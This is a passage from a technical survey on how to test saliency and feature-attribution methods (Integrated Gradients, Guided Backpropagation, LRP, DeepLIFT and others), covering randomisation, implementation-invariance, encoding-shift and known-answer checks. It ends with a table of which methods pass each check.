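A steering correlation of 0.56 is hard to judge without knowing how similar the maps of two random networks would be. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) provides this comparison for a weather model. The model is a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points on a map of the Earth. It predicts the next state of the atmosphere from two past states. Each explanation concerns one variable at one place, such as the rainfall near Hurricane Laura in 2020.

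Lucatelli and colleagues randomised all the weights at once, with five different seeds, and compared four kinds of pair:

1. the trained network's map with a random network's map
2. the maps of two random networks
3. the trained network's map with the input
4. a random network's map with the input

They compared the maps by Pearson correlation. They also ranked the 166 input fields (each is one variable at one time step) by total absolute attribution and compared the rankings by Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of fields two rankings put in the same order.

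Comparing two random networks shows how much similarity arises without any learning. All versions of the model share a graph, which limits the region that can influence a prediction, and a connection that copies the target's latest value to the output, so correct maps for two random networks can be alike. For the hurricane, the maps and rankings from Integrated Gradients were always less similar between the trained network and a random one than between two random ones. The results were stable for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors, and gradient times input did about equally well.

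The controls also expose maps that a single similarity score would misjudge:

| Kind of map | Trained and random | Random and random | Map and input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise seeded with the weights | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, weather model | lower | higher | about 0 |

The noise has an excellent score in the first column, but the second shows that training makes no difference to it. However, a correct gradient map will also score about 0 in both columns if the slopes of random networks are unrelated to each other. So although a gap between the columns is evidence that the map responds to training, its absence is not evidence against the method.

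Guided Backpropagation could well show such a gap. Because trained weights make it remove some of the background, its maps for two random networks should resemble each other more than either resembles the trained network's map. Lucatelli and colleagues randomised everything at once, so their test would not reveal that a method ignores the last layers. They say they wanted a general check, not one for each layer.

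The comparisons with the input again show the effect of the input factor. The signed maps had almost no correlation with the input, but the ranking of fields by absolute attribution partly followed their ranking by size. To test whether Integrated Gradients was simply giving large inputs high attributions, Lucatelli and colleagues set each field to its average in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. The attribution shares matched these changes better than the field sizes did.

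They preferred Pearson's correlation to Spearman's because most of the 4.8 million input values score almost zero in every network, which they expected to inflate a rank correlation. As with the black pixels of MNIST, this reason is sound for absolute scores but weaker for signed scores. However, a few large scores near the target can dominate Pearson's correlation.

Because the design has only one trained network, it can't show how closely the maps of two good models agree. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* includes a control for roughly this. It trained 25 classifiers on top of each image encoder, split them into two halves and used the agreement between the halves' maps as a ceiling. The floor was the agreement with the map of a different image from the same class. It then randomised the classifiers, or the encoder block by block, and compared each correlation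 with these two limits. If the correlation stays near the ceiling, the map is not responding to the randomised weights.

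## Tests that separate a wrong map from an answer to another question

To show that a saliency method is wrong, we need to know which quantity its map is supposed to measure and whether that quantity changed when the model did.

### The target-quantity argument

The argument against a map has three steps:

1. Someone offers the map as a report of a target quantity, such as the slope of the logit at each pixel.
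2. Two models differ in that quantity on the same input.
3. The method gives the same map for both models.

The map must then be wrong for at least one of the models. Reinterpreting the map doesn't help, because any interpretation would give the same answer for both models. Adebayo and colleagues made much the same argument about invariances, but the version above also requires that the target itself differ.

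A method's maps for two functions are rarely identical, but the argument also applies when they are close. If the correct maps are a distance D apart and the method's maps are only e apart, at least one of the method's maps is off by (D − e)/2 or more. For example, f = 3x₁ + x₂ and f′ = x₁ + 3x₂ have slopes (3, 1) and (1, 3), which are 2.83 apart. If a method's maps for these functions are 0.1 apart, at least one of them differs from the correct slopes by at least 1.36.

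This argument can defeat even methods that depend on every weight in the network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) applies a version of it to methods that are complete and linear. Complete methods give scores that add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Linear, in the paper's sense, means that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a family of methods that compute or approximate Shapley values.

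Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who sees a feature's score and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. For each hypothesis, they take the probability that the user decides correctly in the worst case over all models that fit it, then add the two probabilities. A user who ignores the score and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that with a complete and linear method, no rule for reading the score can guarantee a total above 1, because for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. This requires a sufficiently rich class of models, such as ReLU networks of moderate size, and a baseline that is not confined to the immediate neighbourhood of the input.

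Functions of one feature are enough to see the problem. At x = 1, with a baseline of 0:

| Function | Slope | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 3x − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5) | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |

At x = 1, with a baseline of 0, the functions x and 3x − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5) have opposite slopes but the same Integrated Gradients score, so a user can't tell from the score whether to raise or lower x to increase the output. The functions x and ReLU(x − 0.5) have the same slope there but rise by different amounts from the baseline, so the slope doesn't determine the rise. Both methods measure their own targets exactly, so whether a map is wrong depends on the claim it is used to support.

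If two people present different maps of the same quantity, at least one map is wrong. If the maps are meant to show different quantities, each needs its own test, and both could be wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of a single complete and linear method. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, which is a broader claim than the theorem supports. The theorem does not apply to the gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove always gives the right answer about sufficiently small changes to a feature.

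### The change-of-scope defence

The best defence of Guided Backpropagation is that it correctly describes something other than the logit. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of method by their aims. Gradients measure sensitivity, and attribution methods divide the output among the inputs. Signal methods, which it says include DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet, try to isolate the input patterns that stimulate neurons in higher layers. On this view, it is unfair to fault a signal method for ignoring the weights that turn those patterns into a logit. Sarpong and Commey go further and describe every failure in their survey as a method being asked a question "it was not designed to answer".

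Much of this is right. DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation were meant to show what excites a neuron, and their maps depend on the early layers. Someone could learn something from them about which parts of a photograph get through a network's convolutional filters.

If a map could be defended by finding a suitable question for it afterwards, no map could ever be wrong, since even an edge detector's output answers some question. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people don't usually regard edge detection as an explanation method, because it involves no model. They suggest that some saliency methods may in effect be doing unsupervised image processing, such as edge detection, segmentation or denoising.

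One condition for a fair change of scope is that the defender can define the new target without mentioning the method. For example, the target could be the change in the last convolutional layer's activations when a patch of the image is blurred, which anyone can measure without computing a saliency map. "Whatever Guided Backpropagation highlights" fails this condition because it defines the target by the method's own output.

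Even for respectable methods, "the contribution of each feature" is not a definite target until the user specifies how to divide joint effects. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley value gives each feature half, because neither can raise the output alone. Both methods divide the same total of 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

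The map must also track the new target from one model to another. In a small network, Guided Backpropagation doesn't even do this for the target of what passes the early filters. Consider a network from the appendix of Sundararajan and colleagues:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), both features pass the first layer of ReLUs, with values of 3 and 1. But Guided Backpropagation gives the map (1, 0), because x₂ has a negative weight in the next layer and the method blocks the signal. Changing that weight from −1 to +1 changes the map to (1, 1), although the same features pass the first layer. In VGG-16, every patch feeds many neurons with weights of both signs, so the map probably tracks the early filters much better than in this example. The experiments with partly random VGG-16 networks also suggest this, but they produced only saliency maps and did not separately measure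 what passes through the filters.

Finally, users have to know when the scope has changed. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, call the thing to be explained the explanandum and the information that explains it the explanans. A change of scope replaces the explanandum but leaves the explanans, here the picture, as it was. Users can't see the change in the picture, so the caption has to state it. "Guided Backpropagation map for Persian cat" suggests that the picture is about the cat logit. A fair caption would name the layers and leave out the cat. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for papers that use attribution would help, because researchers who follow it state which output they are explaining, whether they took absolute values, and how the method did in at least one randomisation test.

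### Checks with a changed model or class

There is no shortage of ways to evaluate explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with relevant metrics, which they sorted into 41 groups, and still saw no standard procedure. A few simple checks are nevertheless enough to expose most of the faults in the earlier sections. The table applies three of them to f and f′ at the point (1, 5):

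| Map | f = 3x₁ + x₂ | f′ = x₁ + 3x₂ | f, second run | f, with x₁ stored as x₁ + 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 5) | (1, 15) | (3, 5) | (30, 5) |
| Absolute input | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (10, 5) |
| Random numbers | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.3) |

Replacing f with f′ changes the slopes and the contributions. The absolute input stays at (1, 5), so it cannot measure either. The random numbers also change, so noise always passes this test.

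The experimenter has to confirm that the target changed in the respect the map is being used to measure. Suppose someone uses the absolute input only to find the feature with the largest contribution. That feature is x₂ for both f and f′, and the absolute input ranks x₂ first both times, so comparing f with f′ reveals no ranking error. Replacing f with 10x₁ + x₂ does reveal one, because the contributions are then (10, 5) and the map still ranks x₂ first.

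In an image classifier, one can confirm the change by blurring several regions and comparing how much the logit falls in each network. This also addresses the point by Binder and colleagues that pixels the early layers ignore stay irrelevant, since blurring those pixels won't affect either logit. Changing only the last layer is best, so that a map can't pass by responding to changes in the early ones.

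Changing the class works the same way. If f and f′ are the logits of two classes in a single network, the same columns of the table apply. The two classes should depend on different parts of the image, as in the photograph of a cat and a dog. The check can't detect a program that ignores the network and draws a different fixed picture for each class.

### Checks that leave the function alone

If the target quantity stays the same and the map changes, at least one of the maps is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues turned this into a requirement, implementation invariance, that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that the scores could otherwise carry information about the architecture.

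For positive inputs, an engineer could build f from ReLUs in either of these ways:

3 · ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

3 · ReLU(x₁) + 3 · ReLU(x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₂)

Both versions compute the same function, but Guided Backpropagation gives (3, 1) for the shorter one and (3, 3) for the longer one, because it blocks the signal with the weight −2. At (1, 5), the z-plus rule gives (3, 5) and (1.33, 6.67), respectively. Neither method can therefore be measuring a property of the function, such as its slopes or contributions. They could still be measuring something about the network's internal workings. In that case it would be wrong to require implementation invariance, and someone who now defends Guided Backpropagation as a description of the early filters can fairly reject that requirement.

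Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT and LRP can fail as well. Their example compares g with ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which has the same output for every input. At (3, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT, with a reference of zero and its standard Rescale rule, gives (1.5, −0.5) for g and (2, −1) for the other. So does the basic LRP rule if the biases are left out of its denominators. With the biases included, the rule equals gradient times input and gives (3, −1) both times, so the verdict on LRP depends on a detail that users seldom see. (One of Sarpong and Commey's tables lists DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as implementation-invariant, which this example refutes. Another of their tables calls the property conditional.)

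Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second version by subtracting 1 from every pixel and adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate. If a neuron computes w · x + b and the inputs shift by m, replacing b with b − w · m leaves its value unchanged. Both versions had the same weights and predictions, with an accuracy of 98.3%. The maps from the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet stayed identical, while those from gradient times input and LRP changed. Integrated Gradients gave the same maps when the baseline was a black image, but different ones when it was a vector of zeros. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

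Kindermans and colleagues also showed how someone could exploit this by picking a shift that makes a chosen picture, such as a hand-drawn cat, appear in the map for a digit.

The last column of the table above has the same structure. Storing x₁ as x₁ + 9 turns the input into (10, 5) and the function into 3z₁ + z₂ − 27, where z₁ and z₂ are the stored values. The output is still 8, but gradient times input now ranks the first feature highest, with (30, 5) instead of (3, 5). Both maps are correct for their own zero, but a stored zero now means x₁ = −9 instead of x₁ = 0. I would put the fault in the description of the target, which omits what zero means.

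The remedy is to define the baseline as a picture and shift it with the data. Integrated Gradients then always passes, because (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the digits by a checkerboard pattern, Integrated Gradients failed with both of their baselines, but neither was a black picture with the checkerboard added.

Guided Backpropagation passes this check easily, so shifting the encoding can't reveal that it ignores the last layers. Kindermans and colleagues also say that the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet would all fail if the two networks had different weights but identical predictions. That is wrong for the gradient, which depends only on the function the network computes.

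### Repetition and known answers

Running a method twice on the same network and image identifies the random numbers in the table. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrow the principle from psychological testing that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. Deterministic methods pass automatically, so the check matters only for methods that involve chance, such as SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP. For these, Sarpong and Commey's checklist includes the number of samples, the random seeds and an estimate of the variance.

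The random number generator seeded with the network's weights passes this check and the one with a changed model. It fails when an engineer builds the same function with different weights, because its map changes even though the function doesn't. Seeding it with the network's outputs for a fixed list of images would let it pass that check too. Detecting this second version requires a model whose correct map is known.

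For simple functions, calculus gives the correct slopes. At (3, 1), the slopes of g are (1, −1), so its output falls by 1 for each unit that x₂ rises. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet give x₂ a score of zero. The z-plus rule does the same, because x₂ contributes only negatively.

Researchers can design tasks with known answers for image classifiers, and Guided Backpropagation did well on those that Yona and Greenfeld designed. This is compatible with its result on g, because a known-answer test supports only claims about the ability it tests. Their tasks required a method to find the right object, while g requires it to register evidence against the output.

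Dembinsky and colleagues note that people judging maps by eye can't confidently tell whether an odd map comes from a flawed model or a faulty method. These tests also remove that ambiguity, because the answer is known and only the method is in doubt.

Realistic cases are hard to find. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create correct maps by generating images from rules, like those in tests of human visual reasoning. They succeeded only for very simple models, and the results did not resemble those from more complex ones.

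### Why passing proves little

A map that divides the output equally among the features gives (4, 4) for f and (8, 8) for f′ at (1, 5). Its scores change with the model and the class, and they stay the same when one repeats the run, rebuilds the network or shifts the encoding. Tomsett and colleagues mention that such scores also satisfy several published axioms, including implementation invariance. Yet the map contains no information about individual features. A test with a known answer reveals this, because for 3x₁ the map gives half the credit to x₂, which has no effect on the output.

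In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey therefore call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. But whether a method must pass them depends on the claim, as the example of the early filters shows.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP show that a method can pass these tests without being useful. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and computed maps for 20 test examples per network. They then varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded the output. They tried to predict from the feature's score whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. With both methods, the predictions were little better than guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests varied single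 pixels, so they don't show that the maps fail to find larger regions.

These experiments matter because the theorem describes the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time. Their stated conditions don't guarantee this. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.9, the signs differ less than 1% of the time. The result holds if the baseline values average zero.

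They advise defining the task and then querying the model directly. An engineer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the branch can blur the branch and see how the logit changes. A target defined clearly enough to test a map against can often be measured without a map. The map is then mainly an approximation that takes less compute and that the engineer can verify on a sample of images. The measurement also needs care, because Tomsett and colleagues found that common scores based on altering pixels were statistically unreliable for individual maps, and that different scores did not measure the same property.

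### The main methods by check

In the table below, "signed" means the method passes only if the experimenter keeps the signs of the scores. In the random-weights test, a method fails if its map stays largely the same when the last layers are randomised. Grad-CAM passes the shifted-encoding test because it uses only activations and gradients from a late layer, which the shift doesn't change. A blank cell means the evidence discussed so far doesn't show whether the method passes.

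Some entries differ from those of Sarpong and Commey, who list LRP as a single method that passes the parameter test, although its z-plus rule fails. They also list Guided Backpropagation as failing the label test, even though its maps visibly changed in that test.

| Method | Random weights | Other class | Same function, other network | Shifted encoding | Second run | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
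| Gradient | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass for slopes |
| SmoothGrad | mixed | | pass | pass | | pass for linear models |
| Gradient times input | signed | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass for linear models |
| Integrated Gradients | signed | | pass | depends on baseline | pass | pass for contributions, fail for slopes |
| Grad-CAM | pass, less clearly | | depends on layer | pass | pass | |
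| Guided Backpropagation | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | mixed |
| DeconvNet | fail | fail | fail | | pass | fail |
| LRP, basic rule | signed | pass | depends on biases | fail | pass | pass for linear models |
| LRP, z-plus rule | fail | fail | fail | | pass | fail |
| DeepLIFT | pass | pass | fail | | pass | |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | pass | | pass | | | pass for linear models |
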